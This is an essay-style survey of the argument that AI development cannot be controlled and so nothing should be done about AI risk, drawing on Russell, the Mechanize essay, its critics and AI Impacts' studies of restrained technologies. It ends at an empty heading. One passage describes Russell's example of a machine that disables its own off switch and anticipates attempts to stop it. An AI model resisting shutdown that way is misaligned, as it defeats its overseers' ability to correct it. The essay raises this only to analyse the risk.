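# The claim that AI development cannot be controlled, and whether it justifies inaction on AI risk

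## The claim and the argument built on it

Warnings about where artificial intelligence (AI) might lead are almost as old as the field. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. One common reply to such warnings, which doesn't dispute the danger, is that nobody can control research, so there is no point in trying to do anything about the results.

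Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, discusses this reply in a short section of *Human Compatible* (2019) headed "You can't control research". He calls the reply common but names nobody who gives it, and imagines it coming from a fellow researcher alarmed that someone wants to ban his work. Russell words the claim as "banning AI research is impossible" and classes it as deflection, his term for arguments that accept the risks but still end in doing nothing.

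Russell begins his answer by denying that most warnings about AI risk call for a ban on research, though some researchers hear them that way. He allows that this reading would make sense if the only worry were what he calls the gorilla problem, that people could end up at the mercy of more intelligent machines as gorillas are now at the mercy of people. Avoiding that by never building the machines would require constraining research. But recent discussion, he says, has mostly concerned the King Midas problem, named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine that pursues exactly the goal people gave it can do great harm if they left something out. The remedy for this problem is better design. An engineer who worries about containment in a nuclear plant isn't trying to ban nuclear physics, and Russell thinks the same is true of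 people who worry about badly designed AI.

He then offers a precedent from biology to show that people have sometimes controlled research. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to hold off on certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. The main American funder of medical research later refused to fund germline editing, which changes the human genome in ways that later generations inherit, and more than fifty countries outlawed it.

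In *Book Review*, his Slate Star Codex review of the book, Scott Alexander summarizes the exchange as some expert saying that nobody can control research anyway, and Russell giving obvious examples of people controlling it, such as the agreements on gene editing. Alexander counts this among Russell's demonstrations that an argument proves too much. The reply refutes the general claim, because the agreements would have collapsed if nobody could ever control research, and by 2019 they had very nearly held. But it could still be impossible to control AI development, and here Russell is more cautious than Alexander, calling the lesson for AI "mixed". Unlike general-purpose AI, germline editing is an easily identifiable procedure, needs special equipment and human subjects, and falls within reproductive medicine, which governments already supervised closely.

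About twenty pages earlier in the same book, Russell argues for much of his opponents' position. He puts the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars and expects enormous momentum behind the research. He writes that progress comes mostly from mathematical work on whiteboards in laboratories around the world. Nobody knows in advance which equations to ban, and the researchers who advance general-purpose AI are often working on something else, such as game playing or medical diagnosis. He concludes that companies and governments are very unlikely to end progress in AI, and that if this is the only solution to the gorilla problem, nobody is going to solve it. He accepts a good deal of the claim that research is beyond control, but he doesn't accept that this settles what to do.

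In 2019 he wrote that nobody had come up with a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research, but there are now several candidates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list export controls on hardware, licences for building powerful AI and a prohibition on releasing certain models, though they argue that such measures can't be enforced.

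### The argument in steps

The reply usually takes one sentence. Written out in full, it has seven parts:

1. If a technology pays, somebody builds it sooner or later.
2. Knowledge of how to build it spreads.
3. Nobody can foresee where research will lead.
4. If one party stops, its rivals go on.
5. So nobody can control research.
6. If nobody can control research, nobody can do anything useful about the risks.
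7. So nobody should do anything about them.

The first four steps are stronger together because each blocks a way around the others. If one government bans a dangerous line of research, its rivals continue and the work moves abroad. If all the large governments sign a treaty instead, the knowledge has already spread to people outside it. Governments might try to ban only the dangerous part of the research, but they would have to know which part that is, and even experts guess badly. Russell retells how Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. The next morning, another physicist, Leo Szilard, read the report, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Even if a ban survives these problems, whoever breaks it later can still profit.

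Still, each of the four premises is a generalization with exceptions that can be studied historically. Step 5 is the uncontrollability claim, that nobody can prevent, delay or steer AI research to a degree that matters. The premises can make it probable, and more probable for some technologies than for others, but they can't make it a law. Step 7 is the inaction conclusion.

The argument needs step 6 to get from one to the other. Step 6 is logically equivalent to saying that if anybody can do anything useful about AI risk, then somebody can control AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against bioterrorists whether or not they have help from AI. A government can do that without controlling any AI research. A defender of the argument might answer that such measures are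 too small to matter beside the danger. That may be true, but step 6 then becomes a claim about how much these measures help relative to the danger, and its defender has to make that case for each risk.

People who accept much of step 5 don't agree on inaction. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay for their company Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that someone will automate all human work whatever anyone decides, and they want to speed it up. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", but in the same passage he asks for regulation and controls on chip exports. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can keep powerful AI in a few hands, and they recommend building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

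Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, which suggests that Amodei thinks something can help.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept less of step 5 than the others do. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course largely independent of what people choose. Barnett and colleagues come close to endorsing it, claiming that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever choices people make. Even so, the Mechanize essay's recommendation rests on a separate argument that full automation is desirable, with benefits including new medical cures and great material abundance. A reader could accept everything the essay claims about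 inevitability, disagree about the benefits, and want to delay full automation for as long as possible.

### Research, development and deployment

In this debate, the word "research" covers finding out how to build a system (research in the strict sense), building one (development), and putting it into use (deployment). Some of these are easier to police than others. The laws against germline editing, which Russell cites as a precedent, leave most of genetics alone, including most of the knowledge needed to edit embryos. As Russell says, they cover one specific use of that knowledge. The precedent is therefore better evidence that governments can control deployment than that they can control research, although the pause on gene splicing in the 1970s did apply to laboratory experiments.

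AI research produces ideas, such as a new way to arrange a model or a better method of teaching it, that can be shared in a paper or a conversation. Development depends more on physical equipment. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). The developer sets them in a training run, during which computers process an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and repeatedly make small changes to the weights until the model performs well. The computers rely on specialized chips, mostly descendants of the graphics processors in gaming machines, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres.

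The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For language models there is a rule of thumb: about six FLOP for every weight and every token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Take round numbers for illustration, say 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens:

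6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about seventeen days. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, therefore takes a large building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, although researchers may need neither to work out the ideas behind it.

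Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The capability gained from a given amount of training compute is called algorithmic efficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together keep lowering the barrier to entry.

Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send in questions, so they can still cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall it, because the copies are on other people's machines. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats the further spread of such models as something nobody can control. Diffusion here means the spread of knowledge,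 models and equipment from their first holders to others. Economists, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, use the word for the slower process by which a whole society adopts a technology.

They think the benefits and risks of AI both arise mainly from deployment, which laws, safety rules and organizational habits slow down. If they are right, a government with very little control over research could still have a lot of control over the risks. This argument is persuasive for a tool that does nothing until a hospital or a bank adopts it, but less so for a system that acts on its own, which could do damage while its developers were still testing it.

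### Degrees of control

"Control" can also mean several things. A government, a profession or a company might try to prevent a technology permanently or only delay it. It might redirect the work so that a safer version comes first or a different one is developed instead. Or it might allow the work under conditions, such as safety tests or licences. Someone who says that nobody can control AI research could be denying that any one of these is possible, or that all of them are, and some of these denials are more plausible than others.

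Germline editing shows that a technology can be delayed even if it cannot be prevented forever. In late 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that he had altered the genes of three embryos and that babies had been born from at least two of them. Before that, the international consensus against germline editing had held almost completely, and Russell notes that the work had not gone underground or moved to countries without rules, despite fears that it would. An international summit in 2015 had called for restraint until there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of a given use. The legal scholar Henry Greely (2019) describes He's experiment as violating a strong global consensus against germline editing "at this time", which means scientists had agreed to wait rather than to rule it out permanently.

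People in that debate still confused the two. The philosopher Françoise Baylis says in Carnegie Council's *Gene Editing, Slow Science, & Public Empowerment, with Françoise Baylis* (2019) that nearly everyone agreed nobody should be creating such babies, which to her amounts to a moratorium. She complains that many refused to use the word because some people would take it to mean a permanent ban.

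The same slip is easy to make with AI. Step 1 of the argument contains "sooner or later", so it rules out permanent prevention at most. Barnett and colleagues, who make one of the strongest cases for inevitability, say that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, but they think humans cannot forgo it altogether. They describe attempts at steering as barriers in a stream that "only delay the inevitable". Calling this "only" a delay implies that delay has no value, but its value depends on what people can do with the time. Amodei, for example, wants a few years' lead over authoritarian states so that democracies can use the time to build AI more carefully.

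The other premises bear on other degrees of control. The behaviour of rivals mostly makes delay difficult, since one party that slows down alone may achieve little except losing its place. Unforeseeable results make it difficult to redirect research, because you can't avoid a hazard you haven't identified. The spread of knowledge weakens conditions such as licensing, which Narayanan and Kapoor remark that malicious actors can simply ignore. Establishing the full uncontrollability claim requires winning all of these arguments for AI in particular.

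In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago disputes that AI's direction is fixed. He argues that people can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others, an approach called differential technological development. His whole case depends on this kind of redirection being possible, but it would lose very little if permanent prevention turned out to be impossible.

### Controlling research and controlling machines

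"AI cannot be controlled" may also mean either that nobody can restrain the laboratories and governments developing AI or that people cannot control how a finished system behaves. Confusing the two can turn a warning into a dismissal. Russell used the second sense in his book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which refers to keeping power over machines that are more powerful than their makers. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, his magazine article based on the book, uses the same sense when it complains that sceptics have failed to explain why superintelligent systems would remain under human control. Either claim could be true without the other. Research could race ahead with nobody able to slow it and still produce machines that do as people wish. Governments could also have firm control over research but not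 know how to make an advanced system safe, which would give them an excellent reason to stop the research.

Which sense matters more depends on the kind of risk, and the debate involves three. Misuse is intentional harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with a model's help. Accidents are unintended harms from systems that fail at their job. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of sepsis-detection software that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned to rely on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The third kind is harm from systems that act outside human control, pursuing a goal in ways their makers didn't want and can't stop.

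Russell explains this last risk with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even without malice or an instinct for survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed objective. Russell adds that a superintelligent machine would foresee attempts to stop it and take precautions.

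Step 6, the claim that nothing useful can be done without controlling research, is most plausible for superintelligent machines. Doctors can catch a bad sepsis tool, and a laboratory can lock up its pathogens, whether or not anyone controls AI research. But if no defence works against a superintelligent machine once it is running, the only useful time to act is before anyone builds it. Russell agrees about the timing, and he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching what people do. Such a machine would let someone switch it off, because it would take the attempt as a sign that it was doing something wrong.

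Russell presents his remedy as an alternative to curtailing research, and it is one. But it requires AI researchers to replace the way they have always designed machines, so somebody has to redirect the research. If AI development could not be controlled at all, his remedy would fail, and so would a ban, which he never asked for.

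## Whether useful technologies get built whatever anyone decides

The Mechanize essay is the fullest recent defence of the argument's first step, that somebody will sooner or later build any profitable technology. Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree in which every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or install electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. In their view, people discover this tree but cannot choose its shape, which is a strong form of technological determinism.

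People who argue that useful technologies get built whatever anyone decides begin with inventors who independently arrived at the same thing. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passing a current through it. The world still makes its aluminium this way. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later.

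Societies that developed separately have also arrived at similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the populations that gave rise to the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than ten thousand years, yet both societies had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution and that societies tend to find it.

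Their example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They estimate from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that an invention soon follows once its ingredients exist.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are inventions inevitable?", which listed about 150 multiple discoveries, meaning ones that several people made independently at about the same time. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that multiples are the normal case and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One of his examples, summarized in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings were unknown after his death, and other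 scientists made them again, so the findings can't have depended on his particular mind. In its strongest form, Merton's hypothesis is that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". Merton (1963) later remarked that the pattern itself had been noticed many times, by lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

### Competition and the long run

Multiple discovery doesn't explain why a society would have to adopt an invention its members dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in a 2015 article on technological determinism. If several states compete for territory and trade, and one adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed, its rivals can either copy it or lose ground until the adopter conquers them or dominates their markets. After enough rounds, most surviving societies use the technology, whatever their members originally wanted. Dafoe called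 this military–economic adaptationism. He thought determinist accounts work best at a large scale, while accounts that stress human choice work better at a small scale.

The mechanism works only where there is competition. Drago observes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state, which he attributes to a lack of the rivalry that produces states. He means this as an objection to Mechanize, but Dafoe's account would predict it. The Amish can still live without much modern technology partly because no neighbour is threatening to conquer them.

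In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the long-run version of this claim more carefully than most. His technological completion conjecture says that as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasons that general progress keeps making neglected projects easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. The condition is about scientific and technological work as a whole, so it still holds when one line of research is banned, and progress elsewhere keeps making the ban easier to break.

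Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop something and never do it, even though research in general continued. A permanently successful ban would be an example of the second. So no one can use the conjecture to show that permanent bans fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that they do.

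Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time and place, or not at all, with a slow trickle of inventions instead. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

### Five things that might be inevitable

Someone who calls a technology inevitable might mean that it will arrive eventually, arrive around a certain date, come before or after some other technology, or take a certain form, or that a certain person or country will build it. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

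The claim that useful technologies eventually get developed has the best support. The Old World and the New World are the closest we have to two independent tests of it, and both developed farming, cities, writing and states. But two cases are a small sample, and even these don't fully match. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations each developed. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but made no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal. If he is right, a society can understand an efficient technique and still leave it unused for centuries.

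The evidence that the dates of inventions are fixed is weaker. Two chemists finding the same process in one year does suggest that the date was close to settled once the science and the demand were in place. But the gaps between the hemispheres were very long. Mesopotamians were writing by about 3200 BC, more than two thousand years before Mesoamericans. Barnett and colleagues grant that delay may be possible, and they open their essay by offering readers a choice between hastening full automation and waiting for others to bring it about, which implies that its date isn't fixed.

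The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence about dates than it looks, because the ingredients were partly a product of choice. Nvidia's revenue depended on what its customers decided to buy. Drago adds that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although this was not the most profitable use of it. Donors who expected no return put up a billion dollars for OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people inside the company did not believe it would succeed. Drago thinks that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can test that estimate, but it is hard to believe that none of these choices affected the date.

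People can choose which of two technologies to develop first unless one needs the other, as telescopes need lenses. Drago sees no reason why tools for cyberattack must come before tools for cyberdefence, just as making bigger shields doesn't require bigger arrows. His main historical case is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years while it couldn't compete with fossil fuels and which now can. He also cites the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon well before ordinary commercial incentives would have. The energy case does little to undermine the view of Barnett and colleagues, who think control is easy in energy because there are so many substitutes. But their argument requires order to be fixed in general, and their examples only show that it is fixed when one technology needs another. Order can matter even if every technology is eventually developed, because an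 attack does less harm if the defence already exists.

Aluminium is the essay's best example of separate inventors giving a technology the same form, since Hall and Héroult used the same method. Writing is a weaker example because, by the essay's own account, it appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Bostrom's conjecture doesn't cover form, because it concerns capabilities, and different technologies can provide the same capability.

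This is awkward for Barnett and colleagues, because their conclusion is about the form AI will take. They claim that companies will inevitably build AI that replaces workers, whereas others hope for AI that only assists them. Their argument is economic. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any people. Drago expects assistive tools to stay competitive for a long time, partly because they have more potential customers and makers learn to cut costs as sales grow. The robot argument seems stronger to me in the long run, if robots can do the whole job. But it is a forecast about relative costs, and the examples of the telephone and the Aztecs don't show whether it is correct.

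Multiple discovery is evidence that different people could have built the same technology. Hall and Héroult would each have found the aluminium process without the other. It can still matter who gets there first. Bell received the telephone patent partly because of the timing of two filings made on the same day.

### What multiple discovery cannot test

Merton's evidence shows that the absence of one inventor makes little difference while the others carry on. A moratorium or a treaty asks many of them to hold back together, and that is a different experiment. Suppose a hundred laboratories are working on the same problem, and each has a 3% chance of solving it in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

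1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

When anybody succeeds, about 85% of the time at least two laboratories do, so a historian would find a multiple discovery. If one laboratory closes, the chance of success stays at about 95%. If ninety close, it drops to

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The ten that remain would need a century to reach the 95% that the hundred reached in a decade.

The numbers are invented, but they show how Merton and the advocates of restraint could both be right. The example also favours Bostrom's view, because as long as somebody keeps trying at a steady rate, the chance that nobody has succeeded shrinks towards zero. The closures therefore delay the invention but don't permanently prevent it. In reality the delay would probably be shorter than a century, because progress in neighbouring fields would make the problem easier for the ten laboratories still working on it. We can't learn how much shorter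 from a list of multiples, because in the listed cases nobody had organized the inventors to stop.

Such lists also contain only inventions that somebody made. An invention that was possible in 1850 but never attempted left no patent and no rival claimants. Drago makes a similar point about Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years. If the Romans had never made it, he says, nobody would know that anything was missing.

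Penicillin shows that a useful discovery can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a laboratory dish, and he published the finding the next year. Several scientists had independently seen moulds hold back bacteria in the nineteenth century. Although bacterial infections were killing enormous numbers of people, serious development began only in 1939, when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford.

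A determinist could reply that some prerequisite was still missing. This is a reasonable point, since the Oxford team relied on freeze-drying, which was fairly new. But people can nearly always find a missing prerequisite afterwards, and a theory that allows this for every late invention doesn't predict much. The determinist could also say that eleven years is a very short time in the history of medicine. That is true, but it concedes that the date wasn't inevitable. Eleven years is longer than OpenAI, founded in December 2015, has existed, and for AI the date may be what people most want to influence.

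There is a similar gap in the history of the jet engine, one of the essay's own examples. Whittle filed his patent in 1930, and the British Air Ministry took no interest. With an earlier contract he might have been years ahead, although the two engines that ran a month apart in 1937 make it look as if the technology arrived on schedule.

### Replies to the essay

In discussing past attempts at control, Barnett and colleagues claim only that prevention fails for technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This lets them set aside human cloning as a counterexample, since they think it would take decades to give anyone an edge. Drago objects that this is narrower than their opening claim, which was that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place. He also calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because if people could have built something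 and didn't, defenders of the claim can always say that the advantage must not have been decisive.

I think the first complaint is right and the second is only partly right. The narrower claim can be tested if someone judges the size of the advantage before knowing whether anyone built the technology. Many people have made that judgement about AI in advance, and companies have invested accordingly, so the narrower claim fits AI better than most technologies. Whether it is true depends on what happened when people tried to hold back other technologies with large, immediate advantages, such as nuclear weapons and strong encryption.

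Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection. He granted that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but accused the essay of ignoring the possibility that this could change. A civilisation that acted intentionally could choose which branches of technology to develop. He sees a race between people building technology that helps humans coordinate and people building technology that makes human labour worthless. He didn't show that the first group is likely to win, and the record of international cooperation gives only limited reason to expect it to. But nearly all the evidence for inevitability comes from societies that couldn't coordinate on this scale, so it would be a poor guide if societies became able to.

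*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply from a blogger who accepts much of determinism. The blogger believes that how a society produces things explains much of what it is like, and cites research on differences between rice-growing and wheat-growing communities. This is determinism about how technology affects people. It is compatible with thinking that people have some choice over which technologies they develop, though the view that they have no such choice is often called determinism too.

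The essay compares technological development to a stream bound for the valley floor. The blogger replies that much of the world's water is elsewhere, including in mountain lakes and in ice that has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The better part of the reply grants that the destination is fixed and asks how we get there. The blogger thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia separated from it slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. This is a political comparison, and AI could allow less variety. Still, even if the end were equally certain in every case, people had excellent reasons to care how they reached it. The blogger also considers the harm of going slowly, including the children who would die because a technology came too late.

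### Belief in inevitability

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the historian Alex Roland argues that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. His view is a useful counterweight to Dafoe's, since competitive pressure should be strongest in weapons development.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) complain that academics have mostly ignored long-run claims about technology and left them to inventors and futurists. They examine what people assume when they predict that AI will transform society, but they don't test inevitability against cases of restraint or multiple discovery. Some people, like the inventor Ray Kurzweil, treat the transformation as destiny, while Bostrom considers it likely if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

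Fisher and Severini also cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every thirteen years. If so, each advance takes more effort than the last, and new technologies keep arriving only because people keep deciding to spend more on research. AI that does research could reverse this trend, but people also have to decide to fund that AI.

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave competition as one reason to expect superhuman machines, since people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini's most useful point is their reply that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Someone who expects a rival to build it anyway has a reason to hurry, and hurrying confirms the rival's own expectations.

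*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of United States Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described AI's development as unavoidable, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same idea to argue that a pause wasn't feasible. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. This is a good reason to think that nobody can take back existing AI, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can affect the next generation, which somebody still has to train.

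Even so, one company could not end the race by changing its mind, because its rivals would carry on, much as Héroult would have carried on without Hall. For the race to end, most of the competitors would have to stop believing that the others were certain to go ahead, and each would need some reason to think that the rest had stopped believing it too.

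## When valuable or dangerous research has been restrained

Barnett and colleagues hold that people cannot prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages. This is partly a claim about the past, so one clear counterexample would weaken it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for counterexamples.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits doesn't count. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones and worked out how much value people had given up and why. In March 2023 one of the researchers, Jeffrey Heninger, published studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and a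 kind of vaccine trial.

### AI Impacts' three cases

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's climate. The most discussed method is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and perhaps another $100 billion a year indirectly, through effects such as weaker solar power and possibly slower crop growth. It puts the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, so even the least favourable figures give a benefit about nine times the cost. The size of the benefit is open to dispute, though. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, says climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies, and questions whether even research into the method is wise.

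Before 2006, climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments have been harder to start. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, governments rarely fund research on it, and environmental groups organize against particular experiments. Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, describes how the Indigenous Saami people opposed a Swedish project that its organizers abandoned in 2021, and how angry residents of Alameda, California, stopped a sea-salt spraying test in 2024. Opponents can point out that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that is partly because they have stopped the experiments.

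This restraint is weakening. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the start-up hopes to sell its technology to governments. *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (IO+, 2026) says a United Nations biodiversity treaty amounts to a moratorium on large-scale use but doesn't explicitly forbid small commercial experiments. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik with more than 250 participants, only a few years after hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding of the field.

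Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. In his nuclear study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger notes that France embraced it after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy rejected it in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany chose to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Heninger cites economists who estimated that closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year through dirtier air. The benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year.

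The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarizes the three studies, says that safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. That may overstate the effect of regulation, since other changes between the two periods could also have raised costs. Heninger is unsure why the rules multiplied. The regulator may have had little reason to care whether anyone built plants, or activists may have deliberately used regulation to stop them. American builders have completed only two reactors begun since 1978, and Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts their combined cost at about $35 billion.

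To estimate what Americans gave up, Heninger imagines moving a fifth of their electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear plants. He assumes that under better rules nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal:

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas would save hardly any money but would prevent about 2,000 deaths. The government has recently begun to relax nuclear regulations. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* opposes the change, objecting that officials are fast-tracking nuclear projects to power AI data centres.

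In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose, which is faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that such trials could have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. If the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, two months were worth $0.8–1.8 trillion to that country alone. About 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered, but researchers ran a challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

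This estimate depends on Heninger's generous assumption that researchers could have finished the preparations by July 2020. He says the preparations would take at least eight months, so they would have had to start in November 2019, before anybody had identified the virus. He also describes a riskier plan, in which volunteers would meet someone already ill and most of the preparation would be unnecessary. He says this might have saved six months, but calls the figure very speculative. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study's range of one to eight months. Some doctors think the trials weren't needed at all. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke points out that American researchers managed to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine.

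### What did the restraining

Norms among scientists mattered most when a technology was young. Politicians and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the scientific view, and a research community can be small enough for a few prestigious members to determine that view. Crutzen's intervention shows that such a norm can also be fragile.

Decisions about challenge trials depended heavily on who would get the blame. American researchers need approval from ethics committees called institutional review boards, which Congress created in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. People will blame a board if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone will trace the resulting deaths back to it if it delays a vaccine. If the vaccine succeeds, the researchers get the credit. Boards don't have to justify their decisions, and researchers can't appeal against them.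 This probably makes boards too cautious, but it also lets them turn down a project worth billions to someone else.

Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Costs often fall by a roughly constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. Suppose the fraction is 20%. After ten doublings, the cost has fallen to

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of where it began. If construction stops after three doublings, the cost stays at

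0.8³ ≈ 51%

which is nearly five times as high. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power from about 1970. Fewer plants meant less practice in building them cheaply and safely, so they remained expensive, and high costs then discouraged anyone from building more.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether any single actor stood to gain much. A large country that carried out geoengineering might net roughly $10 billion a year, at most about 1% of the global gain. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no electricity company can charge for. AI Impacts has given two answers on challenge trials. Heninger wrote in his study that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by launching a vaccine two months earlier, but AI Impacts doubted this in a later summary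 because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly. If no single actor stood to gain much, these cases show societies forgoing enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence about whether a company or an army would give up something it could keep for itself.

### Genes, weapons and codes

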